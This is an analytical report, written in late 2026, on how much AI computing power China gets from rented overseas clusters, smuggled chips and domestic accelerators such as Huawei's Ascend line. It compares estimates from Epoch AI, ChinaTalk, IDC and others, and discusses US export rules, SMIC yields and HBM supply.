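In the same article, published in April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). It added up the clusters that Chinese companies were known to use in South-East Asia, including one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, and used tender documents to estimate their use of data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. It then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would answer. Because so little is disclosed, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million.

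ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published after the November rule, uses a newer model and estimates that remote access provides about a fifth of China's computing power, down from more than a third in April. Among clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the size useful for training leading models, the share is a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

It also reports that data centres in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, with probable Chinese tenants, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. That increase is hard to reconcile with a total that was already above a million in April and only slightly higher in November, unless the April estimate was too high or the November one is too low. The location of the chips is more certain. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites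 linked to Chinese tenants, so BIS could examine most of the known rentals by visiting those sites.

An October 2026 study by the Institute for Progress put China's total computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report. The total includes Chinese chips, lawful imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. Remote access supplied about 1 million of these, and the institute expected it to supply 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. The rule therefore threatens the planned growth even more than the existing supply.

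### Why the shares differ

| Estimate | Period | Smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Rented abroad | China's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | Not counted | About 1.9 million |
| ChinaTalk, April | Early 2026 | 452,000 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million |
| Institute for Progress | Autumn 2026 | About 1 million | About 1 million | 4.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, November | November 2026 | No figure | At least 1.2 million | At least 6 million |

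Some of these figures follow from the published shares. For example, 22 percent of the Institute for Progress total is about 1 million smuggled chips.

Epoch's estimate that a third of the chips were smuggled is higher than the institute's 22 percent partly because Epoch left rented chips out of the total. Without rented chips, the institute's smuggled share would be 22 ÷ 76, or 29 percent, and ChinaTalk's April figures give 25 percent. Epoch's "more than half" applies to the top of its range, where 1.6 million smuggled chips would outnumber the about 1.2 million that China had bought lawfully or made itself.

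The three central estimates of China's rented computing power range from about 1 million to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The researchers disagree more about China's total, which they put at anywhere from 2.8 million to 6 million, so the estimated rented share ranges from a fifth to more than a third.

A second ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated the computing that China's chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and training runs need, and also arrived at 2.8 million. That result depends on its assumption that only 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment. Assuming 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and 30 percent would give 1.9 million, so the method could have produced almost any estimate in the table.

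### Why seizures and customs records give far lower figures

US authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash in the investigation that caught Alan Hsu, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. At $25,000 for an H100, that sum would buy about 2,000 chips. The 56 servers that Taiwan seized hold about 1,500 H100-equivalents, measured by TPP. The two seizures together equal about half a percent of Epoch's median estimate. Agents can seize chips only before they reach China, but an investigation can uncover years of earlier shipments through one dealer's bank records. Epoch therefore assumes a much higher rate of detection than of seizure.

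Records that name a chip give even smaller totals. C4ADS (2026) found about $21.6 million in tenders and customs data, which would buy fewer than 900 H100s.

Comparing both countries' records of the same trade catches more, because importers have less reason to lie than exporters. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Chinese figure is probably more accurate, because buying a restricted chip is legal in China if the importer declares it. At the price per unit of computing in Epoch's Super Micro estimate, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than a quarter of Epoch's median estimate, from Malaysia alone, though some of the servers may have held no AI chips.

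In July 2025 Bloomberg reported, based on tenders, investment approvals and company filings, that Chinese companies planned to put more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors into data centres in western China. A company can win approval for a data centre without having a supplier for its chips, so these documents show only what the companies wanted. The total is about a quarter of the number Epoch estimates smugglers delivered in 2025, which makes the plans ambitious but not implausible.

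### Compliant cards in place of data-centre chips

A buyer who loses a route can turn to weaker foreign chips that need no licence, rent chips somewhere else, pay a smuggler, buy Chinese chips, or manage with less computing power and release models later. Chinese companies have done all of these since 2025.

Demand for Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 workstation card shows how willing Chinese buyers are to accept less powerful chips. They have ordered more than 6 million, according to a Reuters report in the Indian Express. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent account for over 3 million of these, at about $11,400 each. One source said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million worldwide in 2027 because it is reserving most of its TSMC capacity for Rubin, its next generation of data-centre chips. Another said buyers might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they ordered. A similar card, the RTX 6000D, attracted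 little interest in 2025, when buyers still hoped Washington would allow something better. Nvidia has since discontinued it, and its price in China has doubled.

At the list price, 6 million cards would cost $68 billion. Real demand is probably lower, since customers who expect to receive only a tenth of their order have a reason to ask for more than they need. But the interest is genuine, since Chinese companies had already bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

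Workstation cards cannot replace much of the rented supply. A card that needs no licence has a TPP below 4,800, at most 0.3 of an H100's. Deliveries of 5 to 10 percent would mean 300,000 to 600,000 cards, or no more than 182,000 H100-equivalents, about 15 percent of the 1.2 million that ChinaTalk counts in large rented clusters. Even Nvidia's whole 2027 output of these cards would equal no more than 910,000 H100s. The cards are also poor for training because Nvidia doesn't design them to work together in large numbers. They can still help indirectly, because a company that serves its users with workstation cards can free its H100s to train a new model.

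### Renting elsewhere

Chinese companies preferred South-East Asia to the United States even when they could rent in both. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think-tank, suggests this was because they knew Washington could collect intelligence more easily inside its own borders. The November rule still does not cover renting in Virginia, but ChinaTalk expects the government to deal with that gap. A developer that moves from Indonesia to Norway, where ByteDance already has a cluster, avoids the country licence but not the data-centre control.

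Large deals were already falling through. Oracle called off a planned five-year rental of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November after US officials raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk. The Information reported that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, gave up a $150 million lease of data-centre capacity in Indonesia. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies have abroad.

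Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report of excess capacity in Asian data centres. By late November, rental prices for the B300 had fallen by about 7 percent in a month. A fall so soon after the rule suggests that Chinese tenants are leaving, although new capacity could also have lowered prices. The price of a B300 server inside China rose over the same weeks, so the rule has widened the gap between the machine's cost inside and outside the country.

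### Turning back to smugglers

That gap rewards smuggling, and there is good evidence that buyers turn to smugglers when a lawful route closes. After Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips by July, according to the Financial Times. Epoch converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 15,000 a month. Nvidia had delivered H20s at about the same rate before the ban, with about 224,000 H100-equivalents in roughly 15 months. Some smuggling predated the ban, so smuggled chips didn't fully replace the lost H20s. But Epoch's smuggling estimate for 2025 is three times its estimate for 2024, and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban.

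Smugglers would find it harder to replace rented chips. They would need to bring in 1.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what Epoch estimates they moved in two years, while several governments are watching their usual routes. After Malaysia began to require export permits in July 2025, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Some of that trade probably moved elsewhere, since servers have left Taiwan through Indonesia and Japan.

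### Chinese chips

The market research firm TrendForce (2026) expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. This is consistent with estimates that Chinese chips provide only about a third of the country's computing power, because a share of one year's sales excludes smuggled chips, rented chips and Nvidia chips bought in earlier years. A company that stops renting chips in Johor and buys Ascends instead adds to the market that TrendForce measures, even if it ends up with less computing power.

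Developers differ in how easily they can switch to domestic chips. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Voice of America that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on Nvidia chips abroad, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train models on its Ascend chips, as Feng reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. DeepSeek is moving its code from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether domestic machines can sustain long training runs.

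### Less computing power and later models

Zhipu planned to release its next model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. On 26 November Reuters reported the model was behind schedule, and one source said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.

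The rule is probably not the whole reason for Zhipu's delay. It had been in force for a week when Reuters reported the delay, and existing hosts have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Landlords and chip sellers did start dropping Chinese tenants before they had to, which could have interrupted a training run. But Zhipu was also losing access to the output of Anthropic's models. Anthropic announced in September that it had disrupted efforts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, to train on that output without permission.

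That technique, called distillation, is the main way to make do with fewer chips. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from research into industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap between Chinese and American models, as much as having four times as many chips would. By that estimate, China would be about 13 months behind on computing power alone, but its best models are only about six and a half months behind. If American companies stop distillation while the government closes the rental route, it will be very hard to tell which change slowed Chinese models down.

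ChinaTalk estimates how much the rule alone would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given level of computing power. Every 10 percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to stop more than half of rented computing to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. It could stop much less than that because it exempts recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Recommender systems choose which videos users see, so a generous reading of the exemption could leave much of the computing in Johor unaffected.

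### What it would take to replace the rented chips

Suppose that remote access supplies 24 of every 100 units of China's computing power and domestic chips supply *D*. If Chinese companies lost all of the rented units and replaced them with domestic chips, the domestic supply would have to grow by

growth = 24 ÷ *D*

The Institute for Progress shares put domestic chips and lawful imports together at 54 units. *D* counts only the domestic chips, so it must be below 54, and the growth needed is more than 24 ÷ 54, or 44 percent. ChinaTalk's April count has 904,000 domestic H100-equivalents in a total of 2.84 million, so *D* is about 32 and the growth needed is 75 percent.

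The last figure mixes two studies, because ChinaTalk's own estimate of remote access was 36 units. Keeping to one source at a time gives:

| Source | Rented units | Domestic units | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 24 | Below 54 | More than 44% |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for the end of 2027 | 32 | 35 | 91% |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 36 | 32 | 113% |

The estimate varies widely across ChinaTalk's ranges. If rentals were at the bottom of their range and domestic chips at the top, domestic supply would have to grow by 55 percent. In the opposite case, it would have to more than quadruple. The forecast for 2027 is worse than the 2026 figure because the institute expected rentals to grow faster than domestic supply.

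These percentages are growth beyond what was already planned. Chinese chipmakers were going to make more chips anyway, and Chinese companies were going to use them in addition to their rented ones. If domestic supply grew by 75 percent in a year as planned, buyers would end the year with as much computing power as they started with, but less than they had expected.

The example also treats all computing power as equal. An Ascend with the same rated speed as an H100 can do less useful work if its memory is slower or its software wastes time. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, named software as one weakness of Chinese hardware and noted that developers had trained the leading Chinese models mostly on Western chips. If domestic chips did only 60 percent as much useful work as Nvidia chips with the same rating, replacing 24 units would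 take 40, and the growth needed at *D* = 32 would rise from 75 to 125 percent.

Rented chips sit in much larger clusters than domestic ones, according to ChinaTalk. An equal number of Ascend chips spread over dozens of provincial data centres would therefore replace the inference that Chinese companies do abroad, but little of the training.

This calculation may overstate the effect of the loss because it omits idle capacity. If ChinaTalk is right that only 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment, the country is getting 20 units of work from its 100. After losing 24 units, it could get the same work from the other 76 by raising that rate to 26 percent, without making any new chips. The 20 percent is a rough guess, and some of the idle capacity must be unsuitable or in the hands of owners who won't share it, but China could still recover part of the loss by managing its data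 centres better. Moonshot would benefit only if the owners of the idle chips agreed to rent them out and its engineers could get their training code to run on them.

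## How many accelerators China can make

Chinese companies can replace rented Nvidia chips only as fast as Chinese designers deliver new ones. Published figures for this domestic supply vary widely, partly because some count dies and others count finished accelerators.

### Designs, dies, accelerators and computing power

A company can announce a design years before any chip exists. Huawei, for example, has already named the accelerators it plans for 2028 and 2029. Some of the dies a foundry prints from a design don't work, and one accelerator may need several working dies. The total computing power customers receive is the number of accelerators multiplied by the speed of each.

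Confusing dies with accelerators can double an estimate of output. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). A 910C holds two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 of them. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million accelerators that year, according to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* (2026), a Chinese-language summary. All the models Huawei is making in 2026 hold two dies, so the newer target needs about 3 million dies, nearly double the earlier plan, even though 1.5 million is a smaller number than 1.6 million.

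Counting accelerators also hides how fast they are. Huawei's newest, the Ascend 950, performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That count already includes the factor of two in the TPP formula, so its TPP is 1,000 × 8 = 8,000. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 54,000. A million Ascend 950s therefore match

1,000,000 × 8,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 148,000 B300s

or about 505,000 H200s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so the million Ascends equal about eight days of Nvidia's production.

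### The 3.5 million chips reported for 2026

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies would make 3.5 million AI chips that year, against demand that "far exceeds" 5 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*. Huawei reportedly accounts for about 1.6 million, Alibaba and Baidu together for about 1 million, and the chip designer Cambricon for about 300,000, which leaves 600,000 for smaller companies. Factories outside China reportedly make about 1 million of the chips, although Tom's Hardware describes the total as domestic production.

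Shipment counts from the research firm IDC provide a check. Chinese buyers received 2.008 million accelerators in the first half of 2026, Baptista and Pan reported in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. The company figures below are calculated from IDC's percentages, and the total for Chinese makers assumes a 60 percent share, the minimum in CNFOL's *AI芯片行业* (2026).

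| Maker | Reported output, 2026 | Shipped, January to June | Still to ship, July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.6 million | 572,000 | 1.03 million |
| Alibaba and Baidu | 1 million | About 220,000 | 780,000 |
| Cambricon | 300,000 | About 100,000 | 200,000 |
| All Chinese makers | 3.5 million | About 1.2 million | 2.3 million |

Huawei's figure is plausible, because *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company planned full-scale shipments of its latest chip only for the second half of the year. Alibaba and Baidu would have to ship three and a half times as many chips in the second half as in the first. They may install some in their own data centres that IDC doesn't count, but 1 million looks too high for chips delivered in 2026.

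IDC also expects shipments by all makers, foreign and Chinese, to grow 19 percent in 2026, which implies about 4.8 million for the year and 2.75 million for the second half. If Chinese makers supplied 2.3 million in the second half, foreign makers could supply only 450,000, yet Nvidia alone shipped 678,000 in the first half. If foreign shipments held steady, the Chinese total for the year would be about 3.2 million.

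The figure of 100,000 accelerators for Cambricon fits the company's accounts. Its revenue doubled to 6 billion yuan in the first half, according to Li (2026), in *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges*. That is 60,000 yuan per accelerator, within the range of 30,000 to 200,000 yuan that UDN's *陸AI晶片出貨大爆發 華為、百度領軍 逾九家數量超過1萬顆* gives for Chinese inference chips. JP Morgan forecast 300,000 to 350,000 Cambricon chips for 2026, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports a higher target, but to reach it the company would have to ship four times as many chips in the second half as in the first.

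Demand is harder to measure because buyers inflate their orders, but there is a shortage. Prices for Huawei's 950PR have risen by about 20 percent, and Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### Ascend chips beside the H200 and B300

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed, each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
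| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,500 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 96 or 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |

The Ascend figures come from Epoch AI's data, and the Nvidia figures come from the company's specifications. Huawei's new 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C it replaces, because Huawei cut the silicon area of each die from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. But the 950 is faster for models that use 8-bit arithmetic, such as V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so it processes 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones, at about 780 trillion operations a second.

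The two versions of the 950 are designed for different parts of inference. A model first processes the user's whole question at once (prefill), which mostly requires arithmetic. It then generates the answer piece by piece (decode), which depends more on memory speed. The 950PR, intended for prefill, has cheaper, slower memory. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory for decode and training.

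The link speeds make Huawei's networking look better than it is. In an Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's figure for the 950 is the rate at which a chip can send data into a network of up to 8,192 chips, where messages to distant chips may have to queue. Huawei can still build powerful systems by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of the 910C for about 4.8 million TPP, about a quarter more than the 3.9 million of Nvidia's rack of 72 B300s, but it uses more than five times as many chips.

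Chinese chips are used mostly for inference. UDN reports that when an engineer at a state-owned computing company tested Baidu's Kunlun P800 and an Alibaba chip on models already adapted to them, both outperformed Nvidia's H20. DeepSeek's V4 runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, but DeepSeek trained it mostly on Nvidia's, according to the Financial Times report summarised in ServerNews' *На фоне торговой войны США и Китая Huawei прогнозирует рост выручки* (2026). Companies have used both Huawei's and Baidu's chips for some training, though, and Baidu has built a cluster of 10,000 P800s. DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei's chips, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

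Huawei's Ascend 950DT offers nearly three times as much computing power per dollar as a smuggled Nvidia B300, if the Ascend sells for the roughly $20,000 that Epoch assumes. A smuggled server with eight B300s cost at least $3 million in China in November 2026, or $375,000 a chip. At the $40,000 that Epoch assumes for a B300, Nvidia's chip would instead offer 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the 950DT. The Ascend may sell for less than Epoch assumes, since Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, or only $8,000 for each of 1.5 million chips.

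### Why SMIC struggles with large dies

A lithography machine prints a chip's pattern on the wafer with light. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print very fine lines in one pass. It uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints some layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes machine time and can introduce errors. SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips.

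Errors hurt large dies most, because a single defect can ruin the whole die. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is

yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the die's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch supposes that 70 percent of Huawei's phone chips work. Each measures 137 square millimetres, so *D* is about 0.26 per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, 35 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, but only 18 percent of 665-square-millimetre ones. After losses at the edge, a standard wafer holds about 143 of the smaller dies or 80 of the larger ones, which leaves about 50 or 14 working dies. One wafer would then supply 25 Ascend 950s or seven chips the size of the 910C. Designers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part, so real yields should be higher, but the gap explains why Huawei made its dies smaller.

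This arithmetic also suggests that SMIC has enough capacity to supply Huawei. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. If a fifth of them fail during packaging, Huawei needs about 2.7 million working dies, or 4,500 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts a capacity of 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Even if only one die in ten worked, the Ascend 950 would take about a quarter of the 2026 capacity.

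Chinese developers disagree. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that a shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity would be the main limit on Chinese chips from 2026 to 2028, according to World Journal. Both views can be right, since SMIC has only recently started making chips on N+3, which probably has a small share of total capacity. Phone chips also compete for the same factories, and at the yield above, 50 million of them would take about three times as many wafers as the Ascend 950s. Smaller designers have to wait behind Huawei.

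New capacity takes months to produce accelerators. JP Morgan estimated that a wafer takes six months to become a finished chip, and that packaging and assembly take two more. At that rate, a wafer that SMIC starts in December 2026 would become an accelerator in August 2027.

### Memory from CXMT, stockpiles and smugglers

Huawei can get enough dies, but high-bandwidth memory is scarcer because US rules have blocked direct purchases from South Korea since the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by tracing where the memory for each model would come from. The last column below uses the TPP figures given earlier.

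| Model | Units, 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, helped by smuggled HBM in 2025 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 121,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | About 880,000 |

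A third of these units use foreign memory, and they provide 43 percent of the computing power. The smuggled share is the weakest part of the estimate, because Epoch derived it from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. Epoch calls the result highly speculative. The total is better supported, since it matches the Wall Street Journal's report of Huawei's expectations.

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei would depend on smuggled memory and on CXMT, which is still learning to stack memory dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT started 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Other Chinese chip designers want the same memory, and Epoch assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's output will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028.

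Epoch also tested an extreme case, in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply it. This would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei would still produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

### Packaging and the Ascend 960

China has large, experienced packaging companies, and it can still import most of the machines that bond dies together. But Huawei is asking more of them with each generation. It plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, due in 2028, while SMIC's next process will probably fit only 20 percent more transistors into the same area. If performance depended only on the number of transistors, each package would need

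4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3

times as much silicon as the 950, or about 2,700 square millimetres. That is six or seven dies of the present size. Suppose that attaching a die succeeds 97 percent of the time. A package with two dies would survive 94 percent of the time, and one with seven dies 81 percent. Each failure would also waste more good dies and scarce memory.

In 2025, Huawei scheduled its next chip, the Ascend 960, for the last quarter of 2027, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). On 17 September 2026, it moved the 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR to the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that the new chip doubles performance. If that refers to computing speed,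 the 960's TPP would be about 16,000, similar to the H200's.

Epoch puts the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips in 2027 at about 17.5 times, apparently by comparing Rubin with the 950. The gap would be about nine times with the 960, so the earlier launch halves the nominal gap. Customers may have to wait longer than the launch date suggests. For the 950PR, Huawei sent out samples in January 2026, began mass production in March and planned full-scale shipments for the second half of the year. The earlier launch also doesn't give Huawei more HBM.

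In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is trying this first on phone chips, which are small and run cool, and doesn't plan to use it in an Ascend until 2030. Nvidia expects to sell stacked chips in 2028, made on a much denser TSMC process.

### Software

Software affects how much work each accelerator does, though it doesn't limit how many are made. On one type of Nvidia rack, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. Nvidia's CUDA software has had years of this kind of tuning, while customers complain that Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is hard to use and raises their costs.

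Training is harder than inference on Huawei's Ascend chips. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei has since designed the Ascend 950 to run programs written in the same style as CUDA's, which should make it easier to move code from Nvidia chips. Huawei's AI platform still had only 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026, according to AsiaOne.

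The total of 880,000 H100-equivalents is therefore an upper estimate of the useful work Huawei's 2026 chips can do. UDN reports that adapting Chinese chips to a new model generally takes longer, so their owners lose some of the most valuable weeks after its release.

### What 2027 could bring

Forecasts for 2027 cover individual companies and factories better than the whole industry. JP Morgan expected Cambricon to make 450,000 to 480,000 chips that year, about 40 percent more than in 2026. The Financial Times reported that the two new SMIC plants for Huawei would open at the end of 2026, which should add to the supply of dies.

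A rough figure for Huawei follows from Epoch's assumptions about memory. Chips take about five months to finish after their memory wafers start, so those for 2027 depend on wafers that CXMT starts between August 2026 and July 2027. If its output grows steadily, that is about 32,000 wafers a month. The equivalent for 2026 is about 7,500. Allowing for Huawei's smaller share of CXMT's output in 2027, which Epoch puts at 70 percent, Chinese HBM would be enough for

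240,000 × (32,000 ÷ 7,500) × (70 ÷ 75) ≈ 950,000

accelerators with 96 gigabytes each. If Huawei also makes 750,000 more 950PRs, its output would be 1.7 million units, or about 860,000 H100-equivalents. That is no more computing power than in 2026, because the new Chinese memory would only make up for the exhausted Samsung stockpile. Better yields at CXMT or more smuggling would raise the figure. Switching to the 960 would not raise it much if the chip needs twice the memory for its doubled speed.

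The other designers could also lose foreign production. If foreign factories did make about 1 million of the 2026 chips, much of that output is at risk because of the rule that has closed TSMC's advanced processes to most Chinese designers since 19 November. Designers that move to SMIC must rework their designs for its process and then wait eight months for chips. The Chinese total could therefore stagnate or fall in 2027 even as domestic factories grow.

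Epoch expects Huawei to be able to make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. In an optimistic case for 2030, with HBM production 18 times its level at the end of 2026, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million. By then the main limit would be the speed of its chips.

### Market shares and who counted them

IDC estimated that Chinese makers had 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market in 2025 and Nvidia 55 percent, according to a Reuters report reproduced in SemiWiki's *Beijing pushes domestic chips over foreign tech to cut dependence*. Of about 4 million accelerator cards, Chinese makers shipped 1.65 million, Nvidia 2.2 million and AMD 160,000. Some reports call this the market for accelerator servers, but the percentages are shares of cards, counted equally regardless of performance.

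Nvidia's earlier share of about 95 percent has weaker support. Mills dates it to 2022 without giving a source, while Dir.bg's *Nvidia губи Китай*, a Bulgarian summary of the Reuters report, places it before the US sanctions. The 95 percent figure shouldn't be treated as the first point in the same series.

| Source | What it covers | Nvidia | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Cards shipped, 2025 | 55% | 41% |
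| IDC | Accelerators shipped, first half of 2026 | 34% | More than 60% |
| Bernstein | AI accelerators, 2025 | 40% | |
| Bernstein | Forecast for 2026 | 8% | |
| TrendForce | High-end AI chips, 2025 | | 45% |
| TrendForce | Forecast for 2026 | | Nearly 90% |

Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports the Bernstein and TrendForce figures. TrendForce probably leaves out most of the workstation and gaming cards that Chinese companies have bought instead of data-centre chips, which would explain why it expects foreign makers to keep only about a tenth of the market in 2026, while IDC gave Nvidia alone a third in the first half. Jensen Huang's claim that Nvidia's share has fallen to zero refers to Nvidia's own sales of data-centre chips in China. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included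 smuggled ones.

All these sources indicate that Chinese makers are gaining. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 percent in a year, by IDC's count, and Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. In June 2026, Chinese technology executives told Bloomberg Intelligence that they expected 46 percent of their accelerator spending to go to local chips over the next 12 months, up from 30 percent (The Business Times, *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push*, 2026).

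### State support and equipment controls

The Chinese government supports chipmakers mainly by guaranteeing them customers and factories. It plans to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, with Chinese suppliers providing at least 80 percent of technology such as AI chips. Morgan Stanley estimates that this would raise China's self-sufficiency in AI chips from 42 percent in 2025 to 70 percent by 2030. Huawei and Cambricon already sell everything they can make, so more guaranteed demand will add little to output in the next year or two, but it does give investors a reason to pay for new plants.

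Support for manufacturing should have a more direct effect. World Journal reports that Chinese chipmakers plan to raise production of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, and that Beijing encourages companies to license their processes to one another. Huawei spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development, some of it on a domestic supply chain, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. It has also set up its own chip equipment maker, SiCarrier, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

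Reuters reported that companies building chip factories in China must show that at least half of their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, and that Beijing eventually wants them to use only Chinese equipment. The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* argues that the rule is already working, because the revenue of Naura, China's largest equipment maker, grew 30 percent in the first half of 2025. But that growth came before the rule became public, and Chinese factories already had reason to buy from suppliers that the US government could not cut off. The rule could also slow growth in output if it makes factories replace reliable foreign machines with less proven Chinese ones.

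The United States limits Chinese production by restricting chipmaking equipment as well as chips and memory. Since October 2022 it has required licences for tools going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and the Dutch government does not let ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, sell them to China. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines before 2030. Analysts cited by World Journal expect China to need at least ten years to match existing EUV technology, and the most pessimistic think it could take 50.

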